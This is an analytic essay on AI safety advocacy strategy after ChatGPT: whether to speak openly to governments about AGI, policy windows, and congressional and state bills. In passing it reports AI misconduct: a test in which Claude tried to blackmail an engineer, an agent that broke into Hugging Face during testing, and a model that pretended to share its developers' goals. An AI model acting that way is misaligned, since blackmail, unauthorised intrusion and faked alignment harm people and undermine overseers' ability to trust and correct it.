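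A softened message can also lead to the opposite of the policy its author wants. In a later review of his meetings, Wasil said that Washington usually responds to a dangerous new technology by making sure the United States develops it before its adversaries do. He thought this response failed for AI mainly because of misalignment, the possibility that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. An adviser who tells officials that AI is powerful and dangerous in enemy hands, but leaves out misalignment, gives them a good reason to race. So people who feared a race had reason to say more about loss of control once they had decided to speak at all.

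MIRI also argued for bluntness on the grounds that many organizations were already taking a pragmatic approach, and that some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. Outsiders cannot verify this private agreement, but if the claim is true, it is a reason for some organizations to speak bluntly, though not for all of them to do so. MIRI accepted that it might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term", but an organization that depends on regular access to ministers may be unable to take that risk.

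The premise about trust is the hardest to test because successful concealment leaves no evidence. Habryka feared that people in Washington would notice that a close-knit group with a shared ideology held great influence, and would try to drive out anyone connected with it. His example of hidden influence going badly was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a prominent effective altruist. Before its fraud came to light, FTX pushed for legislation that Habryka believed would have given it a near-monopoly on derivatives trading.

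Politico had already reported on Open Philanthropy's fellows in Congress when Habryka gave this warning. OliviaJ's early impression was that the articles had done very little to block their work. That counts against the strongest form of Habryka's prediction, but a few weeks is a short test, and Politico mostly revealed funding and connections rather than private beliefs about AI. The same network also faced harsher attacks from officials in Washington later.

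Officials may catch inconsistency more easily. García Martínez advised advocates not to change their message for different parties, because politicians talk to one another and would notice. The same problem arises when an adviser discusses only bioweapons in a minister's office but writes about extinction online. The adviser can still start with bioweapons and answer fully if the minister asks about extinction. This keeps most of the benefit of opening with a familiar topic and leaves much less to discover later.

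## The argument that AGI was already salient

The clearest account of why somebody abandoned the discretion norm is a short post from March 31, 2023, by a pseudonymous participant in an online forum for AI safety researchers. Before ChatGPT, the writer had been "slightly against" talking to governments about AGI, fearing that they would invest in it and make it arrive sooner. Because of ChatGPT's reception and the race it started, the writer came to see talking to governments as one of the best remaining ways to avert a catastrophe.

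Most of the post was about what such talks might achieve. The writer saw some chance of a "warning shot", an incident that would alarm American and Chinese officials before anyone had built AGI. The writer wanted governments to be ready to stop the largest training runs within weeks of such an incident, but acknowledged not being a diplomat or knowing what this preparation would involve.

The post drew no comments, so it is evidence of how one person reasoned, not the field. A respondent to the forum question *How did you update on AI safety in 2023* had been similarly surprised. Their estimate of the chance of doom fell from about 30 percent to about 25 percent, mainly because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously, the outcome that followers of the discretion norm had feared.

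### When speaking does more good than harm

The argument behind the reversal was that speaking openly about AGI did harm only by drawing more attention to it. ChatGPT had already drawn that attention, so speaking openly would now add little harm and could still influence how governments responded.

This gives a simple condition. Speaking is worthwhile if

B > d × H

where B is the expected gain from shaping the government's response, H is the harm if a state starts racing, and d is the rise in the chance of that happening because somebody spoke. In other words, d is the chance of a race if advocates speak minus the chance if they stay silent.

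Nobody has measured these quantities, but invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose that before ChatGPT a state had a 20 percent chance of starting to race if advocates kept quiet and a 50 percent chance if they spoke, so d was 0.30. After ChatGPT, the chances were 80 and 85 percent, so d was 0.05. If H is 100 units, the expected harm of speaking fell from 30 units to 5. A gain of 10 units from speaking would therefore justify it only after ChatGPT.

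The world is more dangerous in the second case, because a race is likely whatever advocates do. Speaking is easier to justify only because silence no longer protects anyone. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still wish OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

The argument is strongest when a race is already very likely. If the chance of a race is 80 percent when safety organizations stay silent, speaking to officials can raise it by at most 20 percentage points. If the chance is 40 percent, speaking could raise it by up to 60 points, and the argument then depends on how officials react.

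ChatGPT may have made officials react more strongly. An official who had never used a capable chatbot might have dismissed AGI as science fiction, whereas one who had just watched ChatGPT write a speech might believe the visitor and ask for a budget. In that case, ChatGPT would have made speaking to officials more dangerous, and the earlier silence might have prevented very little. The table's last column assumes a gain of 10 units, with H at 100.

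| Situation | Chance of a race if silent | Chance if advocates speak | d | Expected harm of speaking | Worth speaking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT, as the argument assumes | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 30 | No |
| After ChatGPT, as the argument assumes | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 5 | Yes |
| Before ChatGPT, if officials dismiss AGI | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 2 | Yes |
| After ChatGPT, if officials have noticed only chatbots | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 35 | No |

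The last two rows lead to the opposite conclusion from the argument's, and they are no less plausible in principle. Choosing between the two pairs requires evidence about what officials had noticed.

Some of the attention that made speaking seem harmless came from other people in AI safety who had already spoken. By March 31 the pause letter was nine days old, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time had inspired the forum post. Each organization could be right that its own contribution was small, even if together they considerably raised the chance of a race.

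### Chatbots, AGI and AGI as a strategic prize

An official can be aware of ChatGPT without thinking about AGI. Someone thinking only about chatbots may worry about cheating at school or fake campaign videos, or may want a domestic company to build a competing product. Someone who thinks AGI is possible expects later systems to match people at most intellectual work, and may ask whether anyone could control them. A third view is that AGI is a decisive strategic asset, so the first country to build it would gain lasting power over the others. The discretion norm was mostly about this view, which gives a state its strongest reason to race.

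ChatGPT made chatbots salient almost immediately. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports that the number of AI bills proposed in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and 14 became law. The new state laws covered issues such as police use of AI, profiling, and deepfakes in political advertising, and lawmakers didn't need to know about AGI to pass them.

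The pattern was similar at China's "two sessions", the annual political meetings that opened in Beijing on March 4, 2023. Feng (2023) reported in *China's two sessions 2023* that technology executives attending as delegates wanted a domestic rival to OpenAI and limits on children's use of such products. One thought China might need 10 to 20 years to catch up because it had so little access to advanced chips.

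But one adviser, Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, had already proposed that China treat AGI like "Two Bombs, One Satellite", its Cold War program to build nuclear weapons and reach space. As translated in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, he compared AGI's influence to that of the atomic bomb and called AGI the "strategic high ground" of the next 10 to 20 years. He said that many Chinese experts had thought AGI unreachable six months earlier, and that ChatGPT had made it seem within reach.

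Zhu's proposal supports the salience argument better than anything from Washington that spring. He made it four days before Jason Matheny's first Senate statement and almost four weeks before the forum post, and he connected AGI with military and industrial rivalry on his own. But it is only one proposal, made to an advisory body that does not set policy, and Zhu ran an institute devoted to AGI, so he had good reason to want the state to fund it. None of the five other people whose proposals ChinaTalk covered called for an AGI program. They asked for things like shared computing centers, better data and protection against hackers.

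Some American security analysts had also been watching for AGI before ChatGPT. CSET published its report on China's paths to "general" AI in July 2022. A visitor from an AI safety organization would have added little for readers of that report, but could have had a much larger effect on an official who had thought about AI only as a source of deepfakes.

### What members of Congress have said about AGI

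*What Washington Says About AGI* (zroe1, January 2026) provides the most complete evidence on Congress. The pseudonymous writer used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every member's public statements about AI. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity as a whole, and how far competition with China determined their views.

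The post lists 21 members of Congress as taking AGI seriously, about 4 percent of the 535 seats: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. For another 151 members, or 28 percent, Claude found no substantial statements about AI of any kind.

These figures are rough. The writer warned that the scores were noisy, that politicians change their minds, and that an AI had written much of the code. Checking the quotations revealed at least one minor mistake. Some entries also seem generous. Representative Eric Burlison is quoted as saying that AI will probably be among the most consequential technologies of the century, which is a common opinion among people who have never considered AGI. Representative Dan Crenshaw is listed mainly because he recorded a podcast with Yudkowsky in 2023.

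The method could also miss people, because it covers only members' public statements. A member of an intelligence committee might think about AGI every week and never mention it to a reporter. The 151 members without quotations may have strong views or none.

Even so, AGI is unlikely to have been salient in Congress in the spring of 2023. If about one member in 25 took it seriously in public three years after ChatGPT's release, the share in the first few months was probably no higher. Elections changed the membership in between, but they are unlikely to have removed a large group of legislators who had been talking about AGI.

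A later count is higher, but it includes members of Congress who discussed the idea without necessarily taking it seriously, so the two counts can't be combined into a trend. According to an advocate who briefs European and international officials, 39 members (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats) had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026. Only a handful had done so in early 2023. The advocate credited only about three members with serious action, including Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose bill would require developers to have advanced systems evaluated for loss of control before release.

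The advocate also wrote that the number was doubling about every five and a half months, but that cannot be true of the whole period. If five members had discussed these subjects in early 2023, at that rate all of Congress would have done so by the spring of 2026. Growth from five to 39 over about 40 months means the number doubled roughly every 13 or 14 months. The faster rate may describe a recent period of faster growth.

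Members of Congress were far more familiar with rivalry with China than with AGI. *What Washington Says About AGI* found that most members who spoke about AI had China in mind, and that the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about China. So by 2026, at least, much of Congress saw AI as a strategic contest without having formed a view on AGI. Legislators who already want to beat China are the most likely to hear "AGI is coming" as a reason to hurry, which weakens the argument that advocates had little to lose by raising AGI with members who were already thinking about a race.

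### How members who took AGI seriously responded

The list is a rough test of Holden Karnofsky's fear that listeners would understand AI's power but not its danger. zroe1 described 14 of the 21 members as at least somewhat or possibly concerned about safety. The other seven, six Republicans and the Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin, cared mostly or only about losing to China. Senator Pete Ricketts, for example, suggested that AGI might be the finish line of the AI race.

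A third is large enough to justify some of Karnofsky's concern, though the list doesn't show what caused anyone's view. A China hawk may have started citing AGI to support a position they already held. Some members may also have fears about AI that they don't share in public.

Representative Bruce Westerman fits Karnofsky's account less well. He said humankind might have been better off without discovering AI, then added that "the cat's out of the bag and it is definitely a race". He had noticed the danger and still wanted to win. If many officials think as he does, explaining loss of control to them will not be enough to prevent a race. They would also need reason to believe that other countries would hold back.

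### What pollsters found in 2023

Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials of American counties, towns and cities twice, in the spring of 2022 (524 officials) and in May and June of 2023 (504 officials). Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. In 2022 officials were almost evenly divided over whether AI's effects up to 2100 would be good or bad. A year later 55 percent expected them to be negative and 22 percent positive.

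That is a big change in one year, and it shows that officials well outside Washington had begun to worry about AI. But the survey provides little evidence about whether they saw AGI as a strategic asset. The closest question was how AI would affect the probability of war between great powers, and 24 percent answered that they didn't know. That figure combines both years, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT made officials more certain. Questions about international conflict had the highest rates of uncertainty in the survey. Most of these officials had no part in defense policy, and 57 percent thought it unlikely that they would have to make any decision about AI in the next few years.

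Another problem is that the second wave coincided with Sam Altman's Senate testimony and the extinction statement, so open engagement could have caused part of the change. In that case, the change would not prove that AGI was already getting attention before the engagement began.

Public polls are also weak evidence of salience when the pollster raises the subject, as in the 2023 poll that CAIS cited. When Gallup asked Americans an open question about the country's most important problem more than two years after ChatGPT's release, only about 1 percent mentioned AI.

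### Attention that faded and came back

Attention to AI in Congress seems to have come in bursts, whereas the salience argument assumes that it lasted once ChatGPT had drawn it. Chuck Schumer held three briefings for all senators and nine forums on AI before the end of 2024. According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, members then gave the subject little attention until 2026, when Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public because of its capabilities.

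That account leaves out at least one hearing, held well after 2023. A House committee that monitors the Chinese Communist Party met under the title "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* about machines that escape human control. A Republican, Neal Dunn, asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, calling the hearing the most serious congressional discussion of AGI in history. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a level of awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". If Transformer was right, AGI was not yet salient to these lawmakers when safety organizations began to speak openly.

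By 2026 members of Congress were also reacting to events. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributed new proposals from both parties to fears, after several cyber incidents, that developers were losing control of their models. Sanders called for a permanent ban on superintelligence on September 3, the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president thought might qualify as AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban.

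Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked a panel whether, in racing to build AI, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*. One panelist, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security concerns.

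An advocate who wants to rely on existing attention to AGI has to check that it exists in the office they are approaching that month. The argument that AGI was already salient was stronger in September 2026, when officials were asking unprompted about loss of control, than in the spring of 2023.

Slow growth in awareness also allows a different defense of speaking openly. After safety organizations had talked publicly about catastrophic AI for three years, only about 20 members of Congress had come to take AGI seriously in public. Perhaps d was small because advocates had little power to make an idea salient. That would clear them of blame for starting a race, but it would also lower B, because people who can't get an official's attention can't do much to shape the official's response.

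### The companies were already racing

Someone who favored speaking openly could concede most of this and still argue that governments were not the main concern, because companies were already racing by early 2023. Zhu cited reports that Microsoft had invested more than $3 billion in OpenAI by 2022 and planned to invest another $10 billion. He put recent American government spending on AGI research in university laboratories at more than $2 billion. If private money was already shortening the time to AGI, a government that joined the race would make less difference.

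This lowers H in the formula. If a state's entry would do 40 units of harm instead of 100, the expected harm of speaking when officials have noticed only chatbots would fall from 35 units to 14. That is still more than the gain of 10. Speaking would be worthwhile only if H were below about 29.

H may not have fallen so far. In mid-2023 one forum commenter argued that hardly any companies were close to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have waited longer before its next release. If one more competitor mattered that much, a government with a large budget and no need to make a profit could matter more. Governments can also regulate companies, and a government trying to win the race itself has less reason to restrain the companies helping it.

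The commercial race also increased the benefit of engaging governments, because no company could make its competitors stop, while a government could at least stop those within its borders. The March 2023 post called for that kind of intervention. This version of the argument depends only on two assumptions: that companies would keep racing if nobody told the government, and that a government would be more likely to restrain them than to join the race. It holds whether or not AGI was already salient to officials.

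## The argument that the chance to influence policy was brief

Many advocates thought they should ask governments in 2023 to restrain AI companies, because officials might not listen for long. They saw the months after ChatGPT as a policy window, a limited period in which policy can change because a problem, a proposal and political will coincide.

### What opens a policy window

The idea comes from political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 study of the US federal government. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, Kingdon thought that problems, proposals and politics developed separately, in three "streams". He rejected the view that officials notice a problem, ask for solutions and pick the best one. Attention can shift to a problem overnight, often after a shock. Proposals usually take much longer, because researchers, congressional staff and interest groups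 revise them until they look workable and acceptable. Political will may depend on an election or a change in the public mood.

Major policy change needs a recognized problem, a workable proposal and political support at the same time, and most opportunities for it pass before anyone uses them. Advocates therefore need a proposal ready before officials want one. Having one ready may also prolong the opportunity, since attention sometimes lasts only when policymakers know that a solution exists. ChatGPT drew attention to a problem, but advocates still needed a bill and a majority to pass it.

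The Overton window is a separate idea, which in AI safety usually means the range of views people can voice publicly without being dismissed as fringe. Joseph Overton, who devised it at a Michigan think tank, meant something narrower, which the Mackinac Center's *Lehman Talks Overton* describes as the range of politically realistic policies at a particular time. In either sense, a view can become respectable long before any law is within reach. After the CAIS statement, for example, a senator could discuss extinction without embarrassment even if there was no bill to vote on.

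Kingdon's framework is also better at explaining past decisions than at forecasting. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that critics fault the framework's users for failing to define and measure its concepts consistently. After a law passes, anyone can say that a window was open, but no one can test a forecast that a window will close unless the forecaster specifies the government, the proposal and the date. Ian Hogarth said that governments had until the end of 2023 to take control of access to advanced hardware, but most advocates were vaguer.

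### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI changed its whole strategy in 2023. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI began working on how to make such AI safe. It spoke mostly to technical audiences. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

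In January, MIRI (2024) published a strategy update that put policy and communications above research. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, gave several reasons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that somebody could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new ideas. In a poll of most MIRI researchers the previous fall, the median forecast put AGI nine years away. The public and policymakers had responded to arguments about extinction better than MIRI had expected, and Chuck Schumer had asked guests at his December forum for their probability of doom. MIRI had also lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time.

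Declining hope in research would have been a reason to do policy work even if officials had been no more receptive than before. Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

Bourgon also did not say the chance would be brief. MIRI wanted an international halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon thought that even if policymakers rejected a halt at first, this might be a critical time to set precedents that others could build on after a serious AI disaster. If governments would not agree to a halt, he wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. This is partly an argument for preparing for the next chance to influence policy, and it would hold even if attention faded.

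Some of MIRI's evidence about the public came from Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in Time, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, enforced by an international agreement. According to MIRI, the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, though that traffic would have included people who thought it absurd as well as people who agreed with it. Yudkowsky also wrote that many nonspecialists had reacted reasonably when they first heard about the danger, which had surprised MIRI. The article's appearance in a mainstream magazine and its wide readership are decent evidence that the Overton window had moved, but much weaker evidence of a policy window, since no government was close to adopting the moratorium.

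One of Bourgon's colleagues, who gave her name only as Lisa, disagreed in a footnote. She was almost certainly Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had recently named research manager and who was the only Lisa Bourgon thanked for comments on the update.

Thiergart accepted that MIRI could help with a short-term push for regulation, but thought it had a greater advantage in research. In her view, the field lacked technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, that would persuade government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She also wanted work on how regulators could measure safety. She expected more from these efforts than from "hoping for substantial regulatory success" within one to three years. In Kingdon's terms, MIRI was concentrating on the problem and the politics, while Thiergart thought the policy proposals were not ready.

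MIRI took some of this advice. Lisa Thiergart founded its technical governance team in February 2024, a month after the update, according to her MIRI staff profile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the team's later research agenda, is based on four scenarios for how the world's governments might respond to advanced AI. It favors the one in which countries first build an off switch and later halt frontier AI development together.

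The change had drawbacks. MIRI dropped its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the theory behind aligning AI. One reader of a June newsletter from MIRI (2024) had drafted an open letter opposing this decision, because the research might turn out to be critical, but decided that the team would be healthier in an organization that believed in its work. Another reader, commenting on the strategy update, worried that if alignment appeared to make progress in the next few years, MIRI might lose credibility and find that nobody listened to its other warnings, because it had based its whole strategy on alignment being difficult.

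### What the argument assumes

The general case for acting in 2023 is that attention will fade or the issue will become partisan, that early advice shapes later law, and that people who wait lose both the attention and the influence.

There is good evidence that attention faded. Whittlestone wrote in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that political interest had "waxed and waned dramatically". Her example was the series of international summits that began as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. By early 2025 it had become the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. The G7, a group of large democracies, changed less. According to Lawfare, its 2023 code of conduct for AI developers focused mainly on reducing risk, while in 2024 its leaders also considered AI's benefits.

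The second premise is harder to check, but the history of one threshold gives it slight support. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott suggested to the Senate that rules for large models begin at 10^26 training operations. Two bills from 2026, one in Utah and one in the US House, use the same threshold. It may have come from another source, but technical details do seem to persist once they enter the debate.

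Early advice can also make later law worse. The policy writer Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that governments will rush and lock in a bad approach. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues in reply that if the chance of an AI takeover is around 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than lock-in. The argument is sound if one accepts that estimate, but Ball's is much lower, so the dispute is mostly about how dangerous AI is.

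The third premise depends on the assumption that waiting means doing nothing, but an organization could spend the time writing better proposals. It also depends on there being no second chance to influence policy before it is too late.

### Acting now or preparing first

Suppose an organization goes to officials immediately, with whatever ideas it has, instead of waiting. It has a 70 percent chance of a good result, valued at +10, and a 30 percent chance of a bad one, such as a flawed law or a backlash, valued at −10. The expected value of acting now is therefore 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

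Alternatively, the organization could spend a year preparing. Its advice would then be worth 9, but only if officials were still listening. If the chance of that is 40 percent, waiting is worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, which is less than the 4 from acting now. At 50 percent, waiting is worth 4.5 and is the better choice. The two options are equal at 4/9, or about 44 percent.

The numbers are invented, but the example shows that "the window may close soon" isn't enough to decide the question. Two organizations that disagreed only about whether the chance was 40 or 50 percent would do opposite things, and nobody in 2023 could have estimated it that precisely.

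An organization that had prepared before ChatGPT would not have faced this choice. It could have acted at once for a benefit of 9, 5 more than it would get by improvising. If preparing had taken effort worth 1 on the same scale, it would have been worth doing as long as the chance of an opportunity to influence policy ever arising was above 20 percent (0.2 × 5 = 1).

### The debate about preparation

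In a 2023 post titled *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, a longtime reader of an online forum for AI safety researchers, posting for the first time, asked why almost nobody had prepared media training, slogans or political contacts. They thought 20 years would have been long enough to train people and place them in important policy jobs.

Dan Hendrycks of CAIS replied that he had been preparing since 2022. CAIS ran a writing competition for arguments about AI risk, and he learned from it that he could not crowdsource them. He started an overview of catastrophic risks and then a textbook. He also finished a paper on why natural selection might favor AI over humans, but held it back for months to release it after GPT-4. He thought he had published another paper, on analyzing extinction risk, about a year too early.

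Hendrycks had foreseen the attention better than most, but the projects he listed mostly explained the problem. None was a draft law, which congressional staffers kept asking Akash Wasil for in 2023. Another participant in the thread, who worked at an AI company, had assumed that the field's demands would grow gradually as more people came to agree with it. This participant would have wanted more "huge asks" ready in advance if they had expected such a sudden change.

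Critics said the question relied on hindsight, because in 2015 the field could have prepared for many futures that never happened. The questioner agreed and added a note to the post. Another reply pointed out that the field had been tiny, that voters had cared far more about the economy and health care for 15 years, and that any plan would have become outdated every couple of years.

This is a strong objection to detailed plans. A bill drafted in 2015 might well have regulated the wrong kind of system. If going stale had halved the advantage of preparing, from 5 times the effort to 2.5 times, the chance of a window would have had to be 40 percent instead of 20 percent for preparation to break even. But some preparation stays useful for longer. Knowing which congressional offices care about technology, or how to measure whether a model is dangerous, would have helped in most of the futures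 people could imagine.

Someone who had spent years building educational websites about AI safety blamed the field's culture, saying that it had many thinkers and few doers, and that the thinkers had so little faith in public debate that they sometimes discouraged outreach. The norm of discretion probably made this worse, because people who thought it dangerous to tell governments about AGI had little reason to draft laws for them.

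### What governments did with the first window

By December 2024, President Biden's executive order was in danger, and California's SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most capable models, had failed. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, concluded that the opportunity to influence policy had been too small for the ambitions of the people who tried to use it. Leicht wrote that the bill's opponents had come to know one another during the fight over it and would organize more quickly next time.

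| Measure | Date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | President Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office |
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Still operating, as the AI Security Institute |
| California's SB 1047 | 2024 | Failed |
| California and New York laws on the largest AI developers | 2025 | Enacted |
| Utah's HB 286 | 2026 | Died in the state Senate |
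| Alex Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence (UK) | September 2026 | No government support |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills (US) | 2026 | Not yet law |

Congress did little. Schumer's working group recommended in a 2024 report that at least $32 billion be spent over three years on developing AI and putting safeguards around it. According to *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV, Republican leaders then focused mostly on innovation and made no major push for safeguards. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," Senator John Hickenlooper said in November 2026. Thiergart had doubted that there would be substantial regulatory success within three years, and was right about Congress.

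Leicht treated Britain as an exception because it kept its institute through a change of government. But companies still gave the institute access to their models voluntarily, and the strongest bill before Parliament came from a single MP.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* judged that advocates' early successes in government had "proved fragile", because Trump had revoked the executive order and the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. It is also hard to know how much of 2023's policy progress depended on advocates. In a reply to *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, one commenter insisted that the year's policies did not "just happen" and had taken a huge effort, much of it by people in AI safety. The commenter proposed China as a test of advocates' influence, because worries about extinction had less influence there. China had regulated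 recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022, before ChatGPT. So governments will regulate some uses of AI without prompting from safety organizations, although neither rule was about loss of control.

Leicht thought advocates had asked for too much too early. Rules for dangerous systems that don't exist yet are unpopular because they impose burdens immediately but bring benefits only later. Vivid warnings can also backfire. Some policymakers left early briefings believing AI-designed pathogens were a more urgent danger than later evidence supported, which damaged the credibility of those who had warned them.

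Leicht would have put more of the effort into government institutes, which attract less opposition and can advise officials when the next chance to influence policy comes. To extend the earlier comparison, suppose that asking for an institute has a 90 percent chance of +5 and a 10 percent chance of −2. Its expected value is 4.3, slightly more than that of the bolder attempt, although the best possible result is only half as good. Leicht conceded that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents to draw attention first.

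### State laws and party positions

State legislatures partly made up for the inaction in Washington. In 2025, California and New York passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws require less than SB 1047 would have, which fits Kingdon's account of proposals that soften until enough people can accept them.

The Utah bill shows that even a modest proposal could fail. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wanted large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

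However, views on AI policy had not simply split along party lines. A Republican White House had stopped a Republican's bill, and in June Fiefia unseated a Republican senator with 69.5 percent of the vote. He was also one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year federal freeze on state AI laws.

### The attention of 2026

If the chance to influence policy ended in 2024, another began to emerge in 2026. Eleven AI bills left committee in the US House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

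Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centers, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills. Even so, candidates had a reason to care about AI that they had lacked in 2023. More than two dozen House members from both parties soon joined a new caucus on AI safety.

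The proposals had also become more specific. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before a model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government testers inside companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

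Much of this resembled what witnesses had proposed in 2023. Yoshua Bengio had asked for licenses, and Alstott had asked for independent tests that could block a model's release. The resemblance doesn't prove that the witnesses influenced the bills, since different people may propose the same remedies for the same problem. But it fits Kingdon's view that proposals can circulate for years until events make them useful.

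A crisis can also lead to hasty drafting. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The breach began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

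Passing any of these bills will be difficult. Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, and he can veto what Congress passes. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need many Republicans to join them. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would take effect only 18 months later, which Hashim considers the bill's biggest problem.

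The head of CeSIA nevertheless described 2026 much as people had described 2023. *The current bottleneck is political will* calls the moment a "brief window of attention", opened by Anthropic's model Fable 5, and warns that it is "now or potentially never". The essay also argues that advocates should not simply wait for an accident to persuade officials, because an alarming event changes minds only if people already believe that such an event would be a bad sign, recognize it quickly and know what to do next. When Anthropic published evidence that a model had pretended to share its developers' goals, for example, experts spent the following days arguing about whether this was the warning they had expected.

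The forecast that attention would fade was therefore right, but 2023 was not the last chance. The possibility of another chance raises the value of waiting in the earlier comparison. Suppose the first window has a 40 percent chance of staying open and, if it closes, there is a one-in-four chance that another will open in time. Waiting is then worth 3.6 + 0.6 × 0.25 × 9 = 4.95, compared with 4 for acting early. The advantage of waiting could be smaller, because an organization that acts early may also get a second chance unless it has used up its credibility.

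Whether the second chance to influence policy came "in time" depends largely on when one expected AGI. It came about three years after the first, well within the nine years that MIRI's median researcher expected before AGI. Someone who had expected AGI by 2025 could not have counted on a second chance before then.

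## The argument that silence left the framing to industry

An organization that expected another chance to influence policy still had to consider who would advise officials in the meantime. AI companies were the most likely to do so, and if nobody else spoke up, officials would learn about AGI from companies with a commercial interest in it.

Framing is the choice of which problem people are trying to solve, who caused it and what counts as a remedy. Several true descriptions of one thing can lead to very different policies. Imagine a model that writes excellent software, finds security flaws and occasionally ignores its instructions:

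| Description | Problem | Who causes it | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | Customers get wrong answers or lose private data | The company selling it | Consumer protection, liability |
| A weapon | Attackers use it to break into networks | Criminals and hostile states | Restricted access, export controls |
| A national asset | Another country may build a better one | The rival country | Subsidies, fewer rules |
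| A possible loss of control | People may be unable to correct or stop it | Developers who build what they can't control | Tests before release, power to halt training |

A minister who thinks of the model as a national asset will want to speed up the project, while one who worries about loss of control will want the power to stop it, even if neither believes anything false.

The argument for speaking up has four premises: somebody will explain AGI to officials even if safety organizations don't, companies have the access and the motive to do it, their account will favor their own interests, and independent groups would give officials a better one.

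### Altman's access to Washington

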